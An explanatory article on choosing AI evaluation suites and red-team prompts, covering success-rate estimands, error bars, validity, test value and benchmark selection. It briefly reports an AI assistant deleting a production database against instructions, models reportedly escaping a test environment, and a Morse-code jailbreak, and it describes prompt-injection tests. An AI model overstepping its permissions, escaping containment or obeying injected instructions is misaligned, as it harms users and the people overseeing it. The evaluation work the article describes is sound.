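# Choosing AI evaluation suites and red-team prompts that measure capabilities and risks accurately

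## What can an AI evaluation measure?

In an AI evaluation, testers give a system a set of inputs, score its responses, and infer how it will behave on other inputs. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, companies use them to choose between products, and government institutes use them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A few hundred or a few thousand test inputs represent the far larger number that the system will receive in use. The result therefore depends on which inputs the testers chose, how they scored the responses, and which number they computed from the scores.

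The basic unit of an evaluation is the item, which is one question, task or prompt that a system receives and is scored on. A single attempt at an item is a trial. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule, usually public, so that many systems can take the same test. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a response counts as correct if its final answer exactly matches the right one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes GSM8K as a task and a metric that together represent the more abstract concept of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

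An evaluation suite is a set of evaluations chosen to support one decision or claim, such as whether a model is safe to release. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a success or a failure. Whatever the format, the raw result is a table with one row per system and one column per item, where each cell records how that system did on that item. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls this table the response matrix, and every headline score is a summary of one.

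### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when testers try to bring out its abilities. A propensity evaluation measures what the system tends to do when it has a choice. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the developer's protections, such as trained refusals and filters, hold when someone tries to get around them. Safeguard evaluations rely on red-team prompts, which are inputs that a person or program writes or searches for in order to make a system do something its developer forbids. The forbidden outcome is called the attack goal, and prompts for a single goal can be worded in thousands of ways.

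The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that deals mostly with capability and excludes the other two kinds of evaluation. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a language model for programming, includes both capability and propensity tests, and the results of one can't be inferred from the other. Its capability tests include virology questions, on which the model scored about as well as human experts. Its propensity test assesses honesty by checking for outputs that contradict what the model learned in training.

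Risk depends on both capability and propensity, because a dangerous ability does harm only if something leads the model to use it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes this argument for testing both. The distinction also matters in ordinary products. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A high score on a test of writing database code would not have predicted the deletion.

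A tester can easily measure one of these things while intending to measure another. If a tester puts dangerous chemistry questions to a model whose refusals are active, a low score could mean that the model doesn't know the answers or that it declined to give them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, and to read transcripts for subtle refusals that an average score would hide.

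### One system, several success rates

One kind of evaluation can estimate several different numbers about a system. The number it is meant to estimate is the target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a system can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let $p$ be the chance of success on a single attempt, and suppose the system makes $K$ independent attempts at the same item.

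If a system succeeds on each of $K$ independent attempts with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success, called pass@K, is therefore $1-(1-p)^K$. The chance that every attempt succeeds, called pass^K, is $p^K$. With $p = 0.6$ and $K = 5$, pass@K is 99% and pass^K is 8%, so choosing which one to report can make the same system look strong or weak.

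Which rate to use depends on the decision. The per-attempt rate suits a user who asks once and acts on the answer. The at-least-once rate suits a programmer who can generate five solutions and run automated checks to find one that works. Without an easy way to check, the extra attempts help much less. This rate also suits an attacker who can keep trying, which is one reason published attack rates depend on how many tries the testers allowed. The every-time rate suits a customer-service agent that handles refunds, because customers expect the same correct treatment every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline service, introduced pass^K to measure this rate.

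The formulas apply to one item at a time, and can give badly wrong results when applied to a benchmark's average score. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks of *τ-bench* and had a 25% rate of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task. Putting the 61% average into the formula would give only about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). A natural explanation is that the system could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The table compares two imaginary benchmarks with the same average.

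| Target quantity, K = 5 | Every item has p = 0.6 | Half the items have p = 1, half have p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success | 99% | 84% |
| Success every time | 8% | 50% |

Anything else the attempts share has a similar effect. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when trials share some hidden condition, the true every-time rate is at least as high as the rate the formula predicts from the average. A large gap between the two rates is therefore a sign that the trials were not independent.

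The remedy is to run each item several times, estimate the rates for each item, and then average across items. Suppose a system succeeds on 6 of 10 trials of one item. Both trials succeeded in 15 of the 45 possible pairs, so the estimated chance of succeeding on both of two attempts is 33%. At least one trial succeeded in 39 of the pairs, so the estimated chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts is 87%. Repeated runs take more computing than a single pass through the benchmark, and many evaluators don't do them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes published work on agents (systems that act through tools over many steps) for too often giving only a per-attempt rate from a single run.

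### A rate belongs to the whole set-up

The value of $p$ depends on the population of inputs, the elicitation and the judge, as well as on the model.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the success rate on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", the success rate across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference in generalized accuracy. Neither number measures success on a different kind of question, so a success rate on exam questions may not carry over to what customers type into a help window.

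Elicitation means the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out what a system can do. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, whose low score then reflects the prompt. A test of an agent measures the model together with the software that runs it. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generously resourced set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark. The leading models' scores on such benchmarks often differ by less than that.

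The way an evaluation is scored can change the result even when the system's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking item on which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the item's author had foreseen, but the scoring rule counted it as a failure. The choice of pass mark has a subtler effect. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, sets its pass mark at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small changes to that mark barely affected the ranking of systems, but raising it to 0.90 lowered the rank correlation with the original order (where 1 means an identical order) to 0.74.

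### Sampling error

Suppose the set-up is fixed and a system answers 60 of 100 items correctly. Another 100 items from the same population would probably give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger unseen collection, which lets an evaluator calculate how far the score is likely to stray. For independent items marked right or wrong, the binomial standard error is

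$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the observed share of successes and $n$ the number of items. Here that is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100}$, or about 0.049. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result is 60% plus or minus about 10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. (The approximation is poor when $n$ is small or the score is close to 0% or 100%.)

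Repeating the same items helps less than adding new ones, because repetition reduces only the randomness in the system's answers, not the randomness in which items the testers drew. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt at every item cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and further attempts can't bring the total reduction above two thirds.

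Similar test items provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP asks many questions about each passage, and a system that misreads a passage may miss several of them. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error on DROP was about three times as large as under a calculation that assumes the questions are independent.

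Margins of error on test scores can be wide enough to change conclusions. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, two of the comparison models scored 27.3% and 25.7% on a virology test, with margins of 7.4 and 8.0 points, so the scores are very little evidence of which model is better at the test. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating such margins, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

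### Validity, reliability and calibration

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, so a test with a million items could have a tiny margin of error and still measure the wrong thing.

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A driving test, for example, has content validity if it covers everything drivers must do, including parking and junctions. It has construct validity if the score reflects driving skill rather than familiarity with the examiner's usual route. It has criterion validity if people who score well go on to have fewer accidents. Reliability is how little the score changes when someone repeats the measurement. Two examiners who watch the same learner should reach the same verdict. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an instructor tells a large group of learners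 that each has an 80% chance of passing, about 80% of them should pass.

A test can be reliable without being valid. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers easy to work with by hand. A model might get the same AIME score every time, but that score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Calibration is a property of forecasts, whether they come from an expert, a statistical method or the tested system itself. Accuracy doesn't measure it, because a confident wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both score zero.

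The word "reliability" can cause confusion because it is also used to describe the agent being tested, and a reliable test can measure an unreliable agent. Rabanser and colleagues call an agent reliable if it behaves consistently, copes with small disturbances and can predict when it is likely to fail. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in this kind of reliability.

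### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

A single example can answer some questions about a system, with no need to measure a rate. If a developer claims that no user can get bomb-making instructions out of a model, one confirmed counterexample refutes the claim. The tester has to check that the instructions are genuine and that the judge didn't make a mistake, but it doesn't matter how they found the prompt or how many others failed first. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave such instructions when users asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Hardly anyone writes to a chatbot in Morse code, so a random sample of ordinary conversations would almost certainly have missed it. A tester deliberately trying odd encodings would have had a much better chance of finding it.

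Likewise, a single verified success shows that a system has a dangerous capability, but repeated failures may show only that the testers didn't find the right approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current tests as generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

To measure how often a failure occurs, an evaluator needs a defined population, such as all requests that users send in a month, a sample with a known relation to that population, and a count of every trial, including those in which nothing went wrong. Testers who are searching for failures deliberately break these conditions. For example, a tester might write 200 red-team prompts, drop the hopeless ones, rewrite the near misses and end up with 40 that cause failures. The developer can use those 40 prompts to repair 40 weaknesses, but the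 20% success rate mostly reflects the tester's skill and patience. A more persistent tester would have reported a higher rate for the same model.

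## What should decide which evaluations go into a suite?

A developer building an evaluation suite can choose from hundreds of public benchmarks or commission new tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises making that choice last. The evaluator should first name the decision the results will inform, then describe how harm could come about, work out which capabilities it would require, and set the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. Gekker, Segal and their colleagues work at Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), a company that tests AI systems for security risks.

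### From a decision to a test

Gekker and colleagues illustrate the steps with an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The official worries that it could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. This is a threat model, a general description of who might do harm and how. A risk scenario adds particulars, such as the target and the time frame, that make some tests unnecessary. If the official is responsible for a single state with no nuclear plants, the suite needn't test for attacks on reactors. If the likely attackers are employees of the infrastructure operators, they already know how to program and how the site works, so the suite needn't measure whether the system could teach them these things.

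Such an insider may still be unable to move between machines on the operator's network while running malicious code, so the suite should test for that capability. In general, Gekker and colleagues prioritize capabilities whose absence currently holds attackers back, that make up the hardest part of the work, or that would let attackers operate on a much larger scale. In the example, their threshold is met if the system writes code that spreads through a network and causes damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. Experts should agree on the threshold while designing the suite, because once the results are in, anyone who wants a particular outcome can argue for a threshold that produces it.

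The scenario also affects the scoring. If the danger is a model acting alone, the evaluator needs to know how often it completes an entire attack. But a human attacker may need help with only one stage, and then the model's success at that stage matters even if it never finishes the rest.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives similar advice to outside evaluators who use existing tests. They should state why they are evaluating, define what they want to measure, and consider whether a test really measures it. They then survey the public benchmarks and check each candidate in five ways:

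- what it claims to measure, and whether the items support the claim
- whether it measures the target directly, measures something related, or predicts a later outcome
- whether its difficulty suits the models under test
- whether it has enough varied items, and how likely it is that models saw them in training
- what it costs to run, and whether others have published results on it

The difficulty check matters most for the strongest models because many benchmarks are saturated, meaning that these models all score too high to be told apart. The network also warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score.

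NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators record the intended use of the results, the capability they are assessing, and whether each benchmark measures that capability or is only a proxy for it. It also recommends automated benchmarks for structured tasks with checkable answers, and describes them as less effective where people interact with the system or judgements are subjective.

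Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make reliability an objective alongside capability. Evaluators would then favour benchmarks that let them repeat a task, reword its instructions and record violations of explicit rules. The comment points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when nobody does.

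In August, NIST followed with a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organisations that want to build their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, an organisation using the method sets its objectives before deciding what to measure, and ends by questioning what the evidence means.

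### A worked example: releasing a model with network access

Suppose a developer has a model that can write and run code, and must decide whether to release it with full network access, access only to approved sites, or no access. With full access, the model could open web pages, send messages and connect to other computers. The relevant risk is the additional risk that network access creates. A closed-book virology exam doesn't belong in this suite, because the model would get the same score with or without access.

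The table applies the steps to four scenarios, using invented thresholds. It includes two public benchmarks, CVE-Bench and AgentDojo. In CVE-Bench, agents try to exploit known, severe weaknesses in web applications. In AgentDojo, the material an agent reads while working for a user contains hidden hostile instructions.

| Scenario | Capability or tendency | Candidate tests | Threshold for withholding full access | Gap |
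|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal with no security training uses the model to break into a company | Exploiting a weakness and moving through the internal network | CVE-Bench; a simulated company network | Completes an intrusion in 10% of attempts | Finding unknown weaknesses with normal internet access |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the model send a user's files to a stranger | Ignoring instructions in material it reads | AgentDojo; red-team prompts written for this product | Leaks data in 1% of attempts | Attackers who study the released product for months |
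| The model goes beyond its instructions and alters another organisation's system | Staying within its permissions | Transcripts of long tasks with written limits | Any irreversible violation | Violations too rare to appear in the test |
| A fraudster runs thousands of copies to contact victims | Running a campaign with little supervision | A trial with consenting participants, with and without the model | Doubles the number of people one operator can deceive | Effects of many copies acting together |

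The gap in the intrusion row comes from a conflict that Gekker and colleagues describe. If a test uses a published weakness and the model is online, the model can look up the solution, so success doesn't show that it could discover a new weakness. If the testers disconnect the model, they are no longer testing it under the conditions in which a real attacker would work. A live connection also puts outsiders at risk. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* refers to reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The developer could instead build a simulated internet and plant unpublished weaknesses in it, but that would be expensive, and the model might behave differently on the real internet.

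The missing test for the fraud scenario reflects a gap in the science. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unresolved questions how evaluators can infer real-world effects from capability assessments when many agents interact.

Existing guidance covers little of this table. The International Network's guide leaves out tests of safeguards, propensities, agents, expert-level professional work and human uplift (the extra ability people gain from using a model). It also excludes open-world evaluations, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. Some of its advice carries over to agents, but every row in the table depends on at least one kind of test that the guide doesn't cover.

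The developer still has to decide, so it should record any gaps in testing alongside the results. SecureBio, an outside tester, did this when it assessed OpenAI models. It found that the models regularly steered questions with possible harmful uses towards safer answers. But it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards, so it said it was uncertain how well they would work against a determined user. A developer can sometimes respond to a gap with a restriction, such as a limit on how many copies of a model one customer may run.

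### What a benchmark's name leaves out

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it covers. Several evaluations of models' hacking ability have used challenges from CSAW, a long-running cybersecurity competition, but some of those challenges test general computer science. Gekker and colleagues point to one in which competitors must find a way through a maze, which has little to do with breaking into computers.

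*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) is a search tool that lets evaluators examine individual test items instead of relying on benchmark names. A user describes in ordinary words what they want to test, such as writing functions in the programming language Go. A language model turns the description into three sample questions, and the tool searches 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for those closest in meaning. A language model then removes obviously irrelevant results.

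Ten practitioners checked the results for 71 purposes, giving 4,260 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average relevance rating for everyday applications was 0.74, close to the 0.75 from the language model used as a judge. For purposes that already had a dedicated benchmark, the practitioners' average was 0.58 and the model's was 0.88, so the model's ratings can be much too high.

The tool showed that coverage varied widely within a single subject. The model judged 87% of the items retrieved for writing Python functions to be relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A simple keyword search showed the same trends, which suggests that the imbalance comes from the benchmarks rather than the search method. A company whose engineers write Go would therefore learn little from a general "coding" score.

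Benchmarks on one subject can also rank the same models differently. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on a dedicated benchmark and again on items that the tool had retrieved for the same purpose. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Small samples lower the agreement by chance. The researchers allowed for this by calculating

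$$\Delta = \tau_{\text{gold}} - \tau_{\text{ret}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{gold}}$ is the agreement between the full benchmark and random subsets of it about as large as the retrieved set, and $\tau_{\text{ret}}$ is the agreement between the benchmark and the retrieved items. A large $\Delta$ means that the rankings differ by more than sample size would explain.

For some purposes $\Delta$ was small, and for others the order of the models partly reversed. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could rank near the bottom on passage-completion items about the same religion. Sometimes the two sets of items had little in common beyond a word. In one "puzzle" item the model had to count coloured objects on a desk, and in another it had to help a beginner with a crossword. An evaluator can catch mismatches like these by reading a sample of items before choosing a benchmark.

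### When a test is worth its cost

Even a relevant test is useless if no result would change what the developer does. Suppose releasing a harmless model is worth 10 million dollars, releasing a dangerous one costs 200 million (counting harm to other people), and withholding the model is worth nothing. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous. The expected value of releasing it is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11$ million, so without further evidence the developer withholds it. Release becomes worthwhile only if a test result lowers the chance of danger below $10/210$, or about 4.8%.

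In the table, a test either flags a model as dangerous or clears it.

| Tests used | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance of danger if cleared | Decision if cleared | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test | 90% | 20% | 1.4% | Release | $5.2 million |
| Weak test | 50% | 20% | 6.5% | Withhold | $0 |
| Test that clears every model | 0% | 0% | 10% | Withhold | $0 |
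| Two weak tests with independent errors | 75% by at least one | 36% by at least one | 4.2% | Release if both clear it | $0.8 million |

The strong test clears the model 73% of the time, with a 72% chance that the model is harmless and cleared and a 1% chance that it is dangerous and cleared. The value is therefore $0.72 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 200 = 5.2$ million. A clear result from the weak test lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 6.5%, but the developer would still withhold the model.

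In general, the value of a test before costs is

$$V = \sum_r P(r)\max_a E[U \mid a,r] - \max_a E[U \mid a]$$

where $r$ is a possible result, $a$ an action, and $U$ the payoff. The first term is the expected payoff when the developer chooses the best action after seeing each result. The second is the payoff from the best action without the test. If the same action is best after every result, the two terms are equal and $V$ is zero.

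The value of a test also depends on what else is in the suite. Two weak tests are useful together if they miss different dangerous models, but a second test that only rephrases the first will miss the same ones and add nothing. The weak test is also not worth adding to the strong one, assuming their errors are independent. Even if it flagged a model that the strong test had cleared, the chance that the model was dangerous would be only 3.4%, and the developer would still release it.

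Real developers seldom know these probabilities, but before running a test they can write down which result would change their decision. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises Google DeepMind for reporting six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological capabilities without saying what would change its mind. A test that every current model passes may also be worth keeping if it costs little to run and a later model version could plausibly fail it.

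### Easy proxies and realistic tests

Evaluators can't directly test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses this example to explain why developers rely on proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. Developers also set the alarm level below the point of real danger, because they can't test continuously and a model may improve between tests.

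An easy proxy is better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes to Righetti the argument that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. In the release example, suppose that a proxy flags 99% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. It clears only 18% of models, but a cleared model has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, and the test is worth $1.6 million. As models learn more biology, the proxy will flag more of the harmless ones, and it will have no value once it flags every model.

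This reasoning works only if the proxy is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails the proxy. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* applies those conditions to OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI released the model before finishing a hands-on laboratory test it was developing, and cited three multiple-choice tests instead. The critique disputes whether the scores were low enough to support OpenAI's conclusion. The problem grew with o3, a later OpenAI model, which did well on one of four biology tests and matched or substantially beat the human experts on the others, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their evaluations could not rule out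 harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models.

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti argues for tests that are closer to the real task. A discussion of the essay considers a trial that gives one group of people an AI model and another group none, allows them perhaps three months, and pays anyone who succeeds. If the AI group does much better, that is strong evidence that the model helps. If both groups do well, the task is worryingly easy even without AI, and safeguards on the model probably won't reduce the risk much. Such a trial costs far more than an exam, and the developer may want to release the model before the trial ends. The AI group may also do poorly because its members don't know how to get useful help from the model.

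Some written tests come closer to practical work than others. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considers the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative than two common alternatives, LAB-Bench and WMDP. The Virology Capabilities Test covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers gain through experience, whereas WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in a textbook style and LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general.

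How much realistic testing a developer needs also depends on who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries. On Righetti's assumption, a regulator can't justify a restriction with exam scores alone and needs a realistic trial. Under Miotti and Wasil's rule, a developer whose model scores high on the exam lacks the evidence it needs for release and has to pay for the trial.

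Even clear evaluation results need further assumptions to support a safety argument. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two common ones. The first is that a model which doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't cause harm with it, but testers may have failed to elicit a capability the model has. The second is that evaluators will see warning signs before dangerous capabilities develop, which may not happen if capabilities improve suddenly between tests.

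A developer can reduce the cost by running the proxy on every version and holding a realistic trial only when the proxy no longer rules out the risk. Because the trial takes months, the developer has to start preparing it while the proxy still rules out the risk.

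## Can a few benchmarks or questions stand in for many?

Developers test many versions of a model during training, and running a full suite on each version is expensive. Much of this testing is redundant, because a model that does well at college chemistry usually does well at high-school chemistry too. Evaluators can therefore skip whole benchmarks or ask fewer questions from each one, then estimate the missing scores from the results of earlier models. They must first decide which results matter, because these methods preserve only the scores that evaluators choose.

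### Choosing whole benchmarks

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, starts from a response matrix of earlier models' scores, with whole benchmarks instead of single items as its columns. He puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a score of 2 means two standard deviations above the average earlier model. He then estimates the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, and treats a new model's scores as a draw from a multivariate Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with those correlations. If evaluators run a set $S$ of benchmarks, the best guess for the scores on the others, $U$, is

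$$\hat z_U = R_{US}R_{SS}^{-1}z_S$$

where $z_S$ holds the scores on the benchmarks they ran, $R_{SS}$ the correlations among those benchmarks, and $R_{US}$ their correlations with the rest. When $S$ contains only one benchmark, the formula simply multiplies its score by the correlation.

Suppose a suite has two programming tests, A and B, and a safety test, C. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C has a correlation of 0.1 with each. The share of one test's variance that another explains is the square of their correlation.

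| Benchmark run | Explained in A | Explained in B | Explained in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| B | 0.81 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.02 |

If the evaluator can run only one benchmark, A and B tie, and the evaluator picks A because it is listed first. If a new model scores 2 on A, its predicted score on B is 1.8, with a standard error of 0.44. Its predicted score on C is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.99. Without any testing, the standard error would have been 1, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about safety.

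If the evaluator could choose two tests, the second would be C, because it would explain another 0.99 and B only another 0.19. But C would be chosen third in a larger suite that also had five language tests with correlations of 0.8 among themselves and none with A, B or C. The evaluator would then choose a language test first, because it would explain 3.56, and A second.

Checking every possible set takes too long when there are dozens of benchmarks. Smola instead uses greedy selection, which picks the best single benchmark, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. He recommends a simpler score than the total in the table, called facility location. It credits each benchmark only with its correlation to its best stand-in among the chosen ones:

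$$F(S) = \sum_j \max_{i \in S}\, \max(r_{ij}, 0)$$

This score is submodular, meaning that a benchmark adds less when more of the others are already in the set. A classical theorem therefore guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. For sets of three on Smola's four main score tables, greedy selection reached at least 98.8% on average. The guarantee covers only the value of $F$ under the estimated correlations, so the predictions can still be poor if those correlations are wrong.

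The first version of the paper, from May 2026, used three score tables and recommended a different criterion, mutual information, which engineers use to place sensors. Smola has since withdrawn that recommendation. Mutual information tends to favour a benchmark that the others predict well, even if it predicts them badly. On one table, it usually selected Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, first. The estimated correlations implied that the other benchmarks explained 95% of the variance in Arena-Hard-Auto's scores, but that it explained only 17% of the variance in theirs, compared with 53% for an astronomy exam.

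### How well the chosen benchmarks predict the rest

The current version uses eleven tables of public results, some of which overlap. In each of 50 trials per table, Smola chose benchmarks using nine tenths of the models and predicted the scores of the remaining tenth. He measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the other models. These are the results for the four main tables when he used facility location to choose the benchmarks.

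| Score table | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | One chosen | One random | Five chosen | Five random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a knowledge exam | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| MTEB, tests of text-search models | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MERGED, nine leaderboards pooled | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| BenchPress, scores from papers and developers | 83 × 49 | 34% | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

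Careful selection helps most when very few benchmarks can be run. With five benchmarks, it beats random selection by a statistically significant margin on MMLU but not on MTEB or MERGED. Even a prediction with an $R^2$ of 0.77 has a typical error of about half a standard deviation, which is easily enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

BenchPress shows that estimated correlations can overstate a selection's accuracy when too few models have scores on the same benchmarks. For five benchmarks chosen by explained variance (the total in the A, B and C example), the estimated correlations implied an $R^2$ of 0.76. Predictions for models that Smola had set aside had an $R^2$ of −0.09, which is worse than guessing the average. An evaluator therefore has to test a selection on models that weren't used to choose it.

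The MMLU choices also show that a subject can stand in statistically for others with unrelated content. Facility location picked professional psychology in every trial as the best stand-in for 27 other subjects. Strong models tend to do well at almost everything, so a psychology score can predict a score in an unrelated subject. But five subjects chosen this way have far less content validity than the full exam, and an evaluator who runs only those five won't notice an unusual gap in a model's knowledge of the other subjects.

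The best choice of subjects can depend on how many questions each contains. MMLU subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions, and a method that ignores length may use the whole budget on one large subject. With a budget of 1% of the questions, facility location reached an $R^2$ of 0.84 when Smola divided each subject's gain by its number of questions, and 0.37 when he ignored length. Random selection reached 0.71.

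### Choosing single questions

Evaluators can also shorten a benchmark by dropping questions that tell them little about a model. Item response theory, which Truong and Koyejo bring into AI evaluation from educational and psychological testing, gives a way to estimate how much each question tells them. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a system answers an item correctly as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

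where $\theta$ is the system's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The discrimination, $a$, describes how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Evaluators estimate $a$ and $b$ from the answers of earlier models.

The information an item provides about ability is

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

With $a = 1$, an item provides 0.25 units of information when $P = 0.5$ and 0.05 when $P = 0.95$, because the evaluator learns little from a correct answer when the system was almost certain to give one. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. A hundred items give a standard error of 0.20 at $P = 0.5$ and 0.46 at $P = 0.95$, where the evaluator would need about 526 items to reach 0.20.

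The formula measures how much an item reveals about ability but doesn't account for how much a wrong answer matters. If 95% of models at some level of ability refuse a dangerous request, the formula gives that item a fifth of the value of an evenly balanced one, although the 5% of failures may be what the evaluator most needs to know about. An item almost unrelated to general ability gets an even lower value. With $a = 0.2$, its value can never exceed 0.01, so a method that maximizes information will almost always leave it out.

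### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each question in light of the answers so far, as some computerized exams for people do. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Estimate every item's discrimination and difficulty from earlier models' answers.
2. Give the new system a provisional ability, such as the average of the earlier models.
3. Find the unused item with the most information at that ability.
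4. Score the system's answer and update the ability estimate.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.
6. Use the final ability to compute the probability of success on every item in the benchmark, and average these to estimate the full score.

Suppose abilities among earlier models follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every item has $a = 1$. The system correctly answers a first item of difficulty 0, and its most probable ability rises to 0.40. It then gets the nearest unused item, of difficulty 0.5, wrong, and the estimate falls to 0.08. The standard error is still 0.82. Each item can provide at most 0.25 units of information, so reducing the standard error to 0.3 takes at least 41 items.

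*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, describes several drawbacks of adaptive tests. Each question depends on the previous answer, so evaluators can't run them all at once, and the test may take longer despite having fewer questions. Different systems also get different questions, which makes their results harder to compare or reproduce unless evaluators log every choice. The raw share of correct answers is misleading too, because the procedure tries to pick questions that the system has about an even chance of getting right.

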